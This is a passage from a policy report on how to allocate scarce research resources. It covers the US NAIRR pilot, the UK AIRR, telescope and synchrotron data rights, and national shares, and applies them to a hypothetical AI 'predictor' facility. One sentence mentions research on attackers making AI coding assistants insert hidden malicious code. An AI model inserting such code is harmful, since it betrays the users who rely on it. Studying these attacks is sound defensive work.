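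Reaching all 50 states is an achievement for a two-year pilot, but it shows little about who got most of the computing, because a state with one small project counts as much as a state with a hundred. Counts of institutions have the same problem. *Two Years In*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit that contributes privacy software, says under-resourced institutions make up only a fraction of NAIRR's users, but doesn't give the fraction. NAIRR publishes each project leader's affiliation and allocation, so an outsider could calculate it.

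It is also hard to judge from NSF's highlights how NAIRR projects are divided between fields. The highlights include projects on crop pests, cervical cancer treatment and a virtual environment for testing whether AI models can untie knots. OpenMined reports that the overwhelming majority of proposals it receives involve healthcare data, but that probably reflects the appeal of its privacy tools to hospitals more than the mix of projects across NAIRR.

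### How much computing NAIRR has

In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated the pilot's capacity at 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 calculations a second. That is about the capacity of 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Meta alone planned to buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of that year.

One supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of NAIRR's total computing capacity, and its operators planned to retire it that October. Without Summit, the remaining capacity would equal about 600 H100s, by CSET's estimate. The estimate assumes that every machine runs at full capacity, which rarely happens. CSET also added up the computing time that projects had received and found it was enough to train GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4.

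NAIRR has since gained newer machines. The federally supported systems that Michael and colleagues listed in January 2026 contain about 1,360 H100-generation chips and many older ones. The list appears to give each machine's full size, and other researchers also use them, so NAIRR's share is smaller.

NSF does not expect to catch up with industry. Ellen Zegura, acting head of NSF's computing directorate, says in FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* that there will be capabilities at the very highest end "that NSF will be priced out of". She wants many researchers to have access one level down, close enough to the top that a good idea can move up.

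This is a sensible aim for computing, because a team with a smaller machine can still test an idea on a smaller model. It would work less well for a predictor, because a team using a weaker version might spend a year in the laboratory on an answer that the best version would have rejected.

### What the counts leave out

NSF says access to NAIRR made possible research that many teams would otherwise have found difficult or impossible. As evidence, it describes individual projects, such as a University of Louisiana at Lafayette team's study of how attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. This work may well be valuable, but such examples can't show what the teams would have done without NAIRR.

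The counts also don't measure whether approved teams went on to achieve more than refused ones, whether reviewers chose the most productive projects, or how much of the computing went to people who had no other source. NSF (2025) planned to evaluate the pilot in the 2026 fiscal year if it had the resources. Comparing projects just above and just below the cutoff would be informative, but a lottery among them would be better, for the same reasons as in research grants.

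NSF has since asked for permanent measures of success. Its suggestions include the number of users, their geographic spread, patents, new companies, and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR. That share would rise as NAIRR grew, even if NAIRR only replaced computing that researchers could have found elsewhere.

### Donors who choose what to give

Katie Antypas, who directed NSF's office for research computing, called the partnership with industry "VERY advantageous" because it offers a much richer choice than public resources alone. By April 2025, researchers were using 80% of what partners had contributed. At the end of March, 266 projects had agency resources and 172 had industry resources; some had both.

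Donors can also pause their contributions. In slides from September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed cloud services from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause", and all three were still on pause in January 2026. The slides give no reason. A researcher whose method depended on one of these services would have had to switch to another or wait.

Donors influence which researchers benefit as well as which resources are available. Besides sitting on the matching committee, some take part in Deep Partnerships, in which a company or nonprofit works closely with selected research teams. OpenMined reviewed proposals on Alzheimer's disease, cancer drugs and clinical diagnosis, and found that some were not a good fit. Its one approved partnership, with Indiana University, builds software that removes patients' identities from medical records, which is useful and also the kind of work OpenMined exists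 to promote.

OpenMined, one of NAIRR's donors, complains that in the first year the programme rejected proposals "without clear recourse" and gave partners little chance to talk to applicants before decisions. It says the process improved significantly in the second year.

A worse conflict could arise over research that might embarrass a donor. Testing existing models for security is one of NAIRR's stated uses, and a team that wanted to test a closed model would probably need its developer to donate access. The developer's representative would be present when the committee matched the project to a resource. This is a weakness in the rules, not an allegation against any donor.

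Applicants who want only government resources can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from outside partners. This protects their ideas from companies that might compete with them, but applicants who need a closed model have to give up this protection. If one company owned the only predictor, no applicant would have it. A public allocating body would need the company to commit several years of capacity in advance and to give written technical or safety reasons for turning down any project the reviewers had chosen.

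### A permanent centre without its own computers

On 1 September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into lasting infrastructure. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*, reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, for $35 million over five years. They will coordinate the providers, build a single website for requests, and train and support users.

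NSF bars the centre from spending the money on research computers or on competitions to select new resources. The funding, about $7 million a year, therefore makes NAIRR's administration more secure, but agencies and donors still have to supply the computing. Within a year the centre must submit a plan for handling allocations, so the pilot's procedure could change. NSF also requires a forum in which users elect their own chair and board, and will review the centre's performance after two years.

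Funding for the computers is less certain. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) notes that ACCESS, an older NSF programme, has allocated computing to more than 2,000 institutions, but its current award ends in 2027. The paper also asks whether national resources will reach researchers at poorer institutions, and whether those researchers will know how to use them.

NSF acknowledges that access to AI infrastructure remains "highly uneven" and has announced a $100 million programme for up to ten state and regional hubs. NSF will pay for coordination and training, while universities, states, companies and philanthropists contribute towards the computers. Regions with wealthy universities and donors will probably find it easiest to qualify, so the programme could widen some of the gaps in access that it is meant to reduce.

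NAIRR also has no law establishing it. The Biden administration launched the pilot through an executive order, and the pilot continued after President Trump revoked the order. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* describes the CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would establish NAIRR by statute and include structured access to AI models. Senators reintroduced the bill in 2026, but in September MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* described the pilot as lacking permanent status. The House version, published in April 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025), would require an evaluation at least once a year and a public report of the results.

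### The UK's open call

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) uses a more formal competition. In its *AIRR compute opportunity*, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, invited researchers, companies and public bodies in the UK to apply for between 50,000 and 1,400,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs). The winners use Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips.

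The government's *AI open access call* (2026), which closed on 17 July, budgeted up to 8 million GPU hours. This is roughly a sixth of what Isambard-AI could deliver in a year running continuously. The budget would cover 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest.

Applicants review each other's proposals, as at ALMA, but each assesses up to five instead of ten. If they agree as little as ALMA's reviewers do, the average scores from two separate groups of five reviewers would correlate at about 0.56, compared with 0.72 for groups of ten, so the rankings would depend more on who read each proposal.

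UKRI guards against self-interested marking with separate reviewer pools, each with its own budget. Each person may lead only one application, which also prevents multiple entries in the later draw.

UKRI then sorts proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets hours first, and if its requests exceed the budget, UKRI uses partial randomisation to choose among them. Any remaining hours go to the middle tier, also by partial randomisation, until they run out. Such a draw is awkward when requests differ in size. One project of the largest size uses as many hours as 28 of the smallest, so if a very large project is drawn early, many small ones lose their chance.

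Companies have to cover part of a project's cost. Free computing can make up at most 70% of the total for a small firm doing industrial research, and at most 35% for a medium-sized firm developing a product. This arrangement falls between the free and full-cost rates at American synchrotrons.

Even after awarding access, the government may pause any user to make room for high-priority projects or urgent national needs, though it promises as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. Few people would object to this in an epidemic, but "high-priority projects" could cover much more than emergencies, and the users who lose time have no say in what qualifies. Reserving some of a predictor's capacity for urgent questions would avoid some of these disputes.

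The call's guidance, as updated on 28 September, does not report how many people applied or who won. Success rates by tier, request size and organisation type would help show whether the pools and draws worked as intended.

### OpenAI's proposal and its Genesis commitments

OpenAI has suggested that the US government allocate the use of AI models directly. *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI* (Park, 2025), a letter to the White House science office, proposes a National Frontier AI Access Allocation for universities, national laboratories and nonprofits. Chan Park, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the United States and Canada, compares AI use to telescope time and supercomputing hours. He argues that scientists need to use advanced models heavily over long periods to learn where the models are reliable, and that few scientists can do so.

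Park wants access to be broad, easy to obtain and open to exploratory work. He does not say how large the allocation should be or who would choose among applicants if demand exceeded it. OpenAI would be an obvious supplier, so it stands to gain if a government pays for access. The proposal could still be sound, but a government that adopted it would want several suppliers and its own estimate of a fair price.

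In July 2026 OpenAI made smaller commitments to the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that aims to speed up American research with AI. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) promises about 2,000 researchers $4 million of access to Codex, its coding system. That is about $2,000 each, a tenth of the most that a researcher can receive from Anthropic's AI for Science programme. Another $3 million of model use goes to two large projects. Participating researchers with money to spend can also buy up to $10 million of use for $2.5 million.

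One of the two projects will search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures. The other will try to identify which scientific problems AI can already advance with existing knowledge and data, and which still need evidence from the physical world. If it succeeds, a committee allocating predictor time could use the results to avoid giving units to questions that only an experiment can settle.

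OpenAI restricts its most sensitive offers to people it selects or trusts. Selected laboratory researchers with eligible biology projects can use GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised for bioscience, and trusted laboratory leaders get early access to some new models. Scientists outside the Genesis Mission can't apply for either through this scheme.

### Computing hours and answers

NAIRR and the UK programme mostly allocate computing, and their methods only partly apply to a predictor. NAIRR's matching committee can offer a team a different machine when the team's first choice is full. The work will usually still run, though perhaps more slowly. A committee allocating access to a unique predictor would have no substitute to offer.

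A team that receives GPU hours chooses which model to run and can keep any model it trains after the award ends, whereas a team that receives answers depends on the developer throughout. The developer may update the model halfway through a study, or send certain questions to a weaker one, as Anthropic does with most biology tasks on Fable 5.2. The example facility's committee might award 50 units, and the Guardrail might then withhold 20 of the answers. The facility would need a rule on whether the team gets those units back, and a promise to keep each version of the model available long enough for others to check published results.

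Governments can gain some control by running a company's model on their own machines. OpenAI has installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the US nuclear weapons laboratories share them. This lets a public body allocate computing time and use of the model together, and the company can't end access simply by switching off an online service. The company must still agree to install the model, and if it fears theft, it may agree only for laboratories with very strong security. Most universities could not meet that standard, so they would need a secure national centre to run the model for them.

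## Who should own the answers, and when must they be published?

NAIRR users must make their results openly available, and US synchrotrons waive their fee for researchers who will publish. A team may still want to keep its results to itself for a while first. Most observatories allow this by giving the successful applicant an exclusive-use period before the results become public.

The team does not own the data during that time. ESO (2022) keeps the copyright in everything in its archive and lets anyone reuse the public part with credit. The ESRF, a synchrotron in Grenoble, describes itself as the custodian of raw data from publicly funded experiments. Both facilities keep the data and let the team use it first.

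### How long the head start lasts

The table combines STScI's *HST Data Rights and Duplications*, which covers the Hubble telescope, with STScI's current JWST policies, ESO's policy and ESRF's *After the experiment*.

| Facility | Usual period | When the clock starts | What becomes public sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble | 6 months | when the data enter the archive | data from the largest projects |
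| JWST | 12 months | when the data enter the archive | data from the largest projects |
| ESO | typically 12 months | when the team can download the data | public surveys and calibration data |
| ESRF | 3 years, renewable | at the experiment | whatever the team chooses to release |

At Hubble and JWST, the period of exclusive access to data runs separately for each visit to a target, so a project's first observations can become public before the telescope has made the last. At ESO, the period runs regardless of what the team does.

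STScI's *Extensions of Exclusive Access Period* allows only a project's leader to ask for more time once STScI has accepted the project, and most requests fail. STScI usually refuses requests based on a student's thesis, late funding, or the serious illness of someone other than the leader. It has agreed when the leader took parental leave and when a team member died. These rules are probably hardest on small teams, where one student may do most of the analysis.

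Observatories differ in how long they give teams exclusive use of their data. The US National Radio Astronomy Observatory used to give most teams 12 months and thesis projects 24, according to its *Proprietary Periods and Observational Data Access*. Starting with its 26A semester, it normally gives everyone up to 24 months, counted from the last observation. The IRTF, an infrared telescope in Hawaii, cut its period from 18 months to 12 in 2025.

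For a predictor, the countdown to publication should start when the team receives the answer, because a safety reviewer might hold a sensitive answer for weeks before releasing it to the team. If the countdown started only after the team tested the answer, a team could keep it private forever by never testing it.

### The argument over a zero period

NASA has considered abolishing researchers' exclusive early access to mission data. Physics Today's *NASA science moves toward greater sharing of data and software* quotes a draft policy: "There shall be no period of exclusive access to Mission data". Horizons' *No more data protection for the James Webb Space Telescope?* (2023) reported that NASA wanted to cut JWST's exclusive-access period to six months as a first step.

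Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, argued against the plan in Scientific American's *NASA's Plan to Make JWST Data Immediately Available Will Hurt Astronomy*. An astronomer can spend years on an idea and months on a proposal, and then lose the discovery to someone who downloads the data. Wright expects that threat to make people skip checks and publish mistakes. He thinks students, parents and people with heavy teaching loads would suffer most, because they cannot work faster.

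Eilat Glikman, who teaches at Middlebury College, was nearly scooped despite having a head start on her data. She told NPR, in *What's the fairest way to share cosmic views* (2023), that once the data became public, another group found the same thing in them before she and a colleague had published.

Alessandra Aloisi of STScI favours open access. She told NPR that once data are public, anyone with an idea can use them, often for work unrelated to the original proposal. JWST also has a limited life and nobody can repair it, so a delay leaves astronomers less time to follow up a discovery with the same telescope.

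Wright replies that immediate release would give poorer scientists only data that somebody else is already working on, while exposing their own data to richer rivals. This argument is persuasive where everyone wants to answer the same question, but it does not address the unrelated uses Aloisi has in mind.

There is some evidence from Hubble, whose exclusive-access period STScI cut from a year to six months in 2017 over strong objections. According to *NASA may unlock future James Webb Space Telescope data*, STScI has seen no increase in informal reports of scooping. However, it has no formal procedure for such complaints, and a student might hesitate to accuse a senior scientist. Teams also still had six months of exclusive access, so the change is little evidence of what would happen if they had none.

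In January 2023 STScI had no plans to change the periods and noted that any change needed its international partners' agreement. It later asked an advisory committee that included Wright how to handle reductions "to non-zero values". JWST's default period is still 12 months for ordinary projects, but Large projects and Treasury projects, which produce data for wide use, normally have none. *STScI Announces the JWST Cycle 5 General Observer Program* (2026) says such projects will provide immediate access to more than 2,275 hours of data, about 28% of the 8,009 hours awarded. The example facility could likewise give a head start to a 50-unit project but not to a 500-unit one.

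### Evidence on racing and on restricted data

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein tested whether competition makes scientists careless. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures with objective measures of each structure's quality, and estimated how important each structure looked before anyone had solved it. The most promising structures attracted more competitors, and teams finished them faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that racing caused much of it.

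This supports Wright's fear of haste, but Hill and Stein studied teams that each collected their own data, so an exclusive-use period would not have stopped those races. Their companion paper, *Scooped!* (2025), found that losing a race is harmful but seldom ruinous. Papers from scooped teams were 18% less likely to appear in a leading journal and received 20% fewer citations.

The economist Heidi Williams measured the opposite risk in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). The company Celera sequenced human genes in competition with the public Human Genome Project, charged firms for its data and restricted redistribution. Its restrictions on a gene's data ended once the public project sequenced that gene too, which took two years at most. Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that were public from the start, and followed Celera's genes as they became public. Celera's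 restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%.

Celera's two years of control were no longer than NRAO's exclusive-use period, but they covered a large number of genes at once, whereas a telescope team controls only the observations it proposed. A predictor that answered thousands of questions a year and gave each team exclusive control of its answers could restrict data on a scale closer to Celera's.

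Wider access seems to help scientists with fewer resources most. In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (2020), Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan studied what happened when images from the US Landsat satellites became cheaper and easier to share. They matched about 24,000 publications to almost 3,000 places. Better access increased the quantity and quality of research, and scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained disproportionately. Newcomers often studied neglected regions near their homes.

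Landsat photographs the whole planet routinely, so releasing an image doesn't expose anybody's idea. The study therefore supports opening a library of old answers more strongly than it supports ending the first asker's head start. Hubble's archive supports the same conclusion. In recent years astronomers have published more papers from its archived data than the original teams have from their own observations. But those data would have become public after six or twelve months anyway, so the papers don't show what immediate release would add.

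### Two release rules that lasted

The Human Genome Project allowed no head start. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, its leaders agreed to release stretches of DNA sequence longer than 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours. The main funders in the United States and Britain backed these Bermuda principles, so a laboratory that held back data risked losing its funding. The laboratories had also divided up the genome, and they lost less credit by releasing data early than an astronomer with one original idea would.

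The Protein Data Bank relies on journals, which require authors to deposit a structure before publishing a paper about it. The archive releases the structure when the paper appears. Journals once let authors withhold the details for a year after publication, but the leading ones ended this in the late 1990s. The archive now holds more than 200,000 structures, and Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold.

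Depositing data also lets other researchers find errors. In 2009 the University of Alabama at Birmingham asked for the withdrawal of a group of structures produced by one of its laboratories, after other crystallographers found implausible features in the data.

A predictor's operator would need less outside enforcement, because it would already have every answer. It could release each one automatically when the period ended, as the ESRF does with its data, unless the answer was too dangerous to publish.

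Automatic release would also give a reliable record of the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the predictor gives each of 100 drug candidates a 70% chance of working, and 70 of them work. If teams publish all the successes but only ten of the 30 failures, the public sees 70 successes in 80 cases, or about 88%. The predictor then appears to underestimate the success rate, even though its estimate matched the full results.

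### Should the question be public?

Observatories disclose some information about a project before its data become public. JWST publishes an accepted proposal's title, abstract and targets but keeps the scientific case confidential. ESO immediately publishes technical details of each observation but withholds the abstract until the period ends.

ESO's order suits a predictor better, because the question may contain the team's whole idea. The example facility could announce each team's name and broad subject at the start, then publish the exact question together with the answer. An answer alone would be of little use, because its probability depends on the context the team supplied.

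### When two teams ask the same thing

STScI treats two JWST observations as potential duplicates if they share a target, instrument, mode and spectral settings, and their exposure times are within a factor of four. A team must justify repeating an earlier observation. For Hubble, STScI may also withhold a duplicate from one team until another team with guaranteed time has had its head start. NRAO can instead give both teams the data immediately if one team's announcement of a sudden event triggers the other's approved project.

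NRAO's approach would work better for a predictor. If the first team to ask a question could block everyone else, teams would hurry to claim questions they had no time to investigate. The 200 teams at the example facility could close off up to 10,000 questions a year. If a second team that asks gets the answer too, the head start protects the first team only from people who would not have thought of the question themselves. Both teams should have the same release date, or repeated requests could keep an answer private indefinitely.

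The operator would have to avoid revealing that another team had already asked the same question. A team that got an instant answer without using any of its units could guess that it had a rival. The operator could deduct the usual units, delay the reply, and refund the units once the answer was public. Matching questions would also be harder than matching telescope targets, because two teams may word the same question differently or supply different context.

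Once the exclusive-use period ends, anyone who asks the same question should get the stored answer free, since sending a copy costs almost nothing. If each new question used one unit and 30% of questions already had stored answers, 10,000 units would be enough for about 14,300 questions. Each stored answer would need a date and a version number, because the developers might have retrained the predictor on new evidence since then.

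### Who owns an invention based on an answer?

A US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor under US patent law. A team that asks the AI for a molecule and receives a complete design may therefore have nothing it can patent. If the AI only identifies a promising enzyme and the team designs a molecule to block it, the team has a much better claim.

The example facility could leave such patents with the team and keep a free licence for research. Patents may do less harm to later work than secrecy does. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, on average, patents had no measurable effect on later research. This may be because a patent discloses the invention, whereas Celera restricted access to the information itself.

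The release date affects patents too. Under European law, an invention generally can't be patented once it is public, even if the inventor published it. US law gives inventors a year to apply after their own disclosure. If answers are released immediately, a team could therefore lose its chance at a European patent before it had time to apply.

### One drug-target question under three rules

Suppose a small university laboratory asks whether blocking a certain enzyme would slow a kidney disease. The predictor gives a 70% chance that it would, with an explanation. The laboratory needs eight months to test the prediction in cells, and a large company would need three. The table shows months since the answer and assumes that the company doesn't ask the question itself.

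| Release rule | Laboratory finishes | Company could finish | Others could start if the laboratory gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | month 8 | month 3 | month 0 |
| After six months | month 8 | month 9 | month 6 |
| Never | month 8 | never | never |

Immediate release gets patients a tested result five months sooner, if the company is interested. But the laboratory loses the discovery and has less reason to bring its next good idea to the facility. With a six-month head start, the laboratory finishes a month before the company and has time to apply for a patent on any molecule it designs. The head start has to exceed the difference between the two testing times, which is five months here. A laboratory that needed 14 months would finish second under the six-month rule, so the period should depend on how long tests take in each field.

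Permanent secrecy is the worst of the three for everyone else. If the enzyme is useless, other teams may spend months finding that out. A publicly funded laboratory has little claim to such secrecy, and a six-month delay is a reasonable default for this question. A company that has paid the full cost to keep its results private has a better claim, but the facility should still answer the same question for anyone else who asks. Otherwise the company could gain control of the enzyme just by paying for a query.

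## Should countries that pay more get more queries?

Governments that pay for a shared facility usually want time on it for their own scientists in return. Under a system of national shares, each funding country receives capacity in proportion to its payment. Under open merit, the best proposals win wherever they come from, so a country that pays nothing can receive as much time as one that pays half the cost. Most large facilities mix the two.

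### Four working formulas

ALMA comes closest to fixed shares. Chile gets 10% of the time for hosting the telescope, and the three funding regions divide the rest. The table gives the Joint ALMA Observatory's figures for the main array in Cycle 13.

| Region | Hours offered | Share of the total | Hours requested | Oversubscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1,451 | 33.7% | 14,753 | 10.2:1 |
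| North America | 1,451 | 33.7% | 11,165 | 7.7:1 |
| East Asia | 968 | 22.5% | 7,799 | 8.1:1 |
| Chile | 430 | 10% | 2,233 | 5.2:1 |

An hour requested by astronomers in Chile is about twice as likely to be granted as one requested by astronomers in Europe, although Chilean proposals rank lower on average. Astronomers from places without a share of their own requested another 1,523 hours, and all the regions with shares contribute time for them.

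JWST is close to open merit, but two partners are guaranteed a minimum share of observing time. According to STScI's *JWST Proposal Submission Policies*, scientists in the European Space Agency's (ESA) member states must get at least 15% of the time and those in Canada at least 5%, averaged over the telescope's lifetime. STScI has met both minimums through ordinary selection. Europe won 30% of the time in the first year, according to ESA's *Announcement Archive*. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz report that Europe won 26.5% in Cycle 5 and Canada won 5.6%. ESA has the same minimum on Hubble, and European-led proposals won 19.4% of the orbits in Hubble's Cycle 33, according to STScI.

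Countries that contributed nothing to JWST also do well. STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) lists nine successful project leaders in China, six in Japan and three in India. About one accepted project in ten has a leader from outside the United States, Canada and ESA's member states.

The ESRF at first allocated beamtime on merit, and later adjusted for what each country paid. According to an evaluation for NordForsk, which funds Nordic research cooperation, scientists in Germany and Italy consistently got less beamtime than their countries paid for, while those in the UK, Spain and the Nordic countries got more. In 2004 the ESRF's Council decided to keep allocating 80% of beamtime on merit alone and to favour countries below their share when allocating the other 20%.

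The SKA Observatory is building two large arrays of radio antennas, in Australia and South Africa, and plans to tie access more firmly to payment. *Access Rules and Regulations for the SKA Observatory* (Chrysostomou, Breen and Bourke, 2024) makes each member's access proportional to its financial contributions. Chrysostomou and colleagues assume that 5% of the time will be open to scientists from any country, but the observatory's Council has yet to confirm the figure. Only scientists in member countries may lead the largest projects.

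*SKA Observatory Access Policy* (Ball, 2023) requires a unanimous Council vote to change the proportional principle, so one large funder could block a move to open merit. However, a member can open its own observing time to everyone if the Council approves.

### What happens to the ranked list

The simplest way to apply national shares is to go down the ranked list and skip a country's proposals once its share is used up. This can exclude very good proposals. The SKA's committee will therefore mark the best proposals as high priority, and the observatory will try to schedule all of those first. It will consider national shares only when it chooses among the rest. If a member's access keeps differing from its share over several rounds, the observatory may intervene more directly.

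ALMA also starts from a single ranked list. When staff build the observing queue, they consider each region's share of time, the arrangement of the antennas, and the usual weather. A proposal can therefore lose to a lower-ranked one for reasons unrelated to its country, which makes it hard for outsiders to isolate the effect of the regional shares.

Applying the shares over several years distorts the ranking less than applying them every year. JWST's minimums cover the whole mission, so if Canada's proposals were weak one year, STScI would not have to move them up the ranking.

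### Who pays for a joint project?

Many teams have members in several countries, so a facility with national shares must decide which countries' shares a project's use counts against. Suppose a 50-unit project at the example facility has a leader and one colleague in country A, two colleagues in country B and one in a country that pays nothing. All five work at different institutions.

| Charging rule | Charged to A | Charged to B | Charged to open capacity |
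|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's country only | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| SKA: half to the leader, half divided among the rest of the team | 31.25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Nordic formula: equal parts for each institution in a paying country | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The Nordic formula comes from NORDSYNC, the consortium through which Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden belong to the ESRF. They use it to divide their joint bill.

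If the facility charged only the leader's country, teams would have a reason to name a leader from whichever country had units to spare. The SKA's rule halves the gain from doing so but does not remove it. Strict limits can also affect whom scientists choose to work with. When the ESRF capped some members' beamtime, users told NordForsk's evaluator that teams from those countries might become less attractive partners, regardless of their scientific standing.

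If several projects use the same observation, the SKA observatory will also divide the charge among their countries. A predictor's operator could do the same when teams from different countries ask an identical question, provided it waits until the answer is public before dividing the charge, so that no team learns early that it has a rival.

### The example facility under three rules

Suppose countries A, B and C pay 50%, 30% and 20% of the example facility's costs. On merit alone, their scientists would win 40%, 25% and 10% of the query units, and scientists in non-paying countries would win the remaining 25%. A compromise would reserve 10% of the units for non-paying countries and divide the other 9,000 among A, B and C in proportion to their payments.

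| | Strict shares | Merit alone | 10% reserved for non-payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (pays 50%) | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| B (pays 30%) | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,700 |
| C (pays 20%) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Non-payers | 0 | 2,500 | 1,000 |

C has the most to complain about under merit. If the facility costs $10 million a year, C pays $2,000 for each unit its scientists receive, while A pays $1,250 and B $1,200. C also can't be sure of its 1,000 units. It would win 20 of the 200 projects on average, but chance alone could easily make that 12 one year (600 units) and 28 the next (1,400 units). C's science minister would find both the price and the uncertainty hard to defend in a budget debate.

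Strict shares reduce scientific value because weaker proposals can beat stronger ones. Suppose each group submits proposals in proportion to its merit share, so that C sends 120 of the 1,200, and the groups' proposals are equally good on average. C would then win with proposals ranked as low as about 400th overall, while A's would start losing at about 250th. Even the best proposal would lose if it came from a non-paying country.

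With ten reviewers per proposal, assumed to be as reliable as in the lottery estimates, strict shares would lower the winners' average quality by about 0.15 standard deviations compared with selection by merit. The 10% reserve would lower it by about 0.05, because it admits the 20 best projects from non-payers. A small reserve therefore avoids most of the scientific loss, which comes from shutting non-payers out completely. The loss would be larger if C's proposals were weaker than the others, as they may well be in a country with few experienced researchers.

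The ESRF's management likewise believes that favouring under-served countries in 20% of the allocation has not significantly reduced scientific quality, because peer review is too uncertain to separate proposals near the cutoff. Management was judging its own policy, but ALMA's figures on how often reviewers disagree make the claim plausible.

### Do shares keep countries paying?

The main argument for national shares is that governments will stop paying if other countries' scientists get the benefit. There is some evidence for this from the ESRF. It allocated beamtime on merit for its first ten years, and its members later changed what they paid.

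In 2010 the UK and Italy reduced their contributions, which had been 14% and 15% of the members' total. The ESRF responded by limiting them to 10.32% and 13.41% of beamtime for three years. Italy had been getting less beamtime than it paid for, which fits the argument, but the UK had been getting more and made the larger cut. NordForsk's evaluator writes that members had been forced to reduce their payments, which suggests that pressure on national budgets mattered more than dissatisfaction with beamtime. The cuts outlasted the three years. In January 2022 the UK paid 10.5% and Italy 13.2%, according to ESRF's *Highlights 2021* (2021). France, the host, still paid 27.5%, and Germany, which had also been getting less than it paid for, had gone only from 25.5% to 24%.

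The evidence is clearer that countries will take more than they pay for if they can. The Nordic countries joined as a consortium paying 4%, the minimum for a full member, partly to pay less than a share based on national income. They used between 5.2% and 6.4% of the beamtime every year from 2005 to 2010. Part of the extra use reflects good proposals, which a merit system is supposed to reward.

The ESRF charges members that exceed their share by more than an eighth, so the Nordic countries, whose share was 4%, had to pay extra for using more than 4.5% of beamtime. In 2009 they used 5.9%, almost 50% more than their share, but the fee of €541,100 added only 16% to their regular contribution for 2011. Spain refused to pay such fees, so the ESRF limited it to its 4% share. The Nordic countries have since raised their regular share to 5%, according to the ESRF. Charging for overuse may have encouraged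 this, but NordForsk's evaluation was finished too early to explain the increase.

Limits on some members can also lead to overuse by others. When the ESRF capped the UK and Italy, other countries' scientists could win the freed beamtime. The Nordic delegation said it would not automatically pay if this took its use above 6%.

JWST shows that open merit can last when a partner does not have to renew its payment every year. ESA supplied the optics for one instrument and the telescope's launch rocket, and it can't take either back. A predictor would need money for computing and reviewers every year, so a dissatisfied country could withdraw much more easily. The SKA also depends on continued payments. A member that leaves will count as a non-member from that day, and its scientists will have to compete for whatever open time there is.

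Countries might also wait for others to pay for construction and join once a facility works. European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, charges associates that join late an entrance fee as well as a contribution to running costs. The SKA's founding treaty, published by the UK government as *Convention Establishing Square Kilometre Array Observatory* (2022), lets the Council admit new members by unanimous vote and set their terms.

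Countries would be especially tempted to wait for others to fund a predictor if its answers become public after six months, because a country that pays nothing could still read them all. It would give up only the chance to choose the questions and the head start on the answers. Countries would therefore pay only if they valued those two things enough, and they might not pay under a rule that didn't guarantee them a certain number of questions.

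### Let the bill follow the science

A facility can base each country's payments on how much access its scientists use, rather than allocating access by payment. NORDSYNC's members have divided the consortium's bill this way since 2008, according to the beamtime each country's scientists used in an earlier three-year period. Scientists can then compete for beamtime on merit, and countries whose scientists win more of it pay more afterwards.

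At the example facility, A, B and C would win 7,500 units between them on merit. If they split the whole $10 million in proportion to use, each would pay about $1,333 per unit, including the cost of serving non-payers. C's annual bill would fall from $2 million to $1.33 million, which would remove its main complaint.

Basing bills on past use makes them less predictable. Norway's part of the Nordic contribution rose from 14% to 25.6% when the new formula took effect, then fell to 18.6% three years later. A finance ministry might also discourage its scientists from applying, to keep its bill down. Averaging use over more years, or limiting how much a bill can change at once, would reduce both problems. Someone would still have to pay for the facility before anyone had used it.

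### Countries too small for a share

A strict share is of little use to a very small payer. The ESRF's smallest associate contributes 0.3%, which would entitle it to 30 units at the example facility, less than one project needs. Such a country could save its units for two years or join a consortium, as the Nordic countries did.

Scientists from a country that pays nothing have fewer options. ESRF's *Users from Non-Contracting Party Countries* lets them either join a team from a member country or apply for time from a management reserve, which is open only to proposals of exceptional scientific quality or technical benefit. The first option requires them to find a partner, and the second holds them to a higher standard than scientists from paying members. A fixed reserve such as the SKA's open time is fairer because scientists from non-paying countries can at least see how much time is available.

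### Paying with a site, electricity or experts

A country may contribute something more useful than money, as Chile did by offering ALMA a site. If the example facility gave its host 10% of the units, as ALMA does with its observing time, and kept another 10% for non-payers, the funders would divide the remaining 8,000. A would pay half the costs and get 4,000 units, no more than it would get on merit alone.

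A host doesn't always have that much bargaining power. Few countries have the high, dry land that ALMA needs, but the ESRF could have gone to Dortmund, Roskilde, Strasbourg or Trieste, and France secured it for Grenoble by offering, with Germany, to pay a major part of the cost. France also benefited from hosting, because in the early years companies there won a larger share of the ESRF's contracts than the country's contribution would have justified, even without counting construction. Data centres can be built in many places, so a predictor's host should probably pay extra, as France did, unless it offers unusually cheap power, or security that others can't match.

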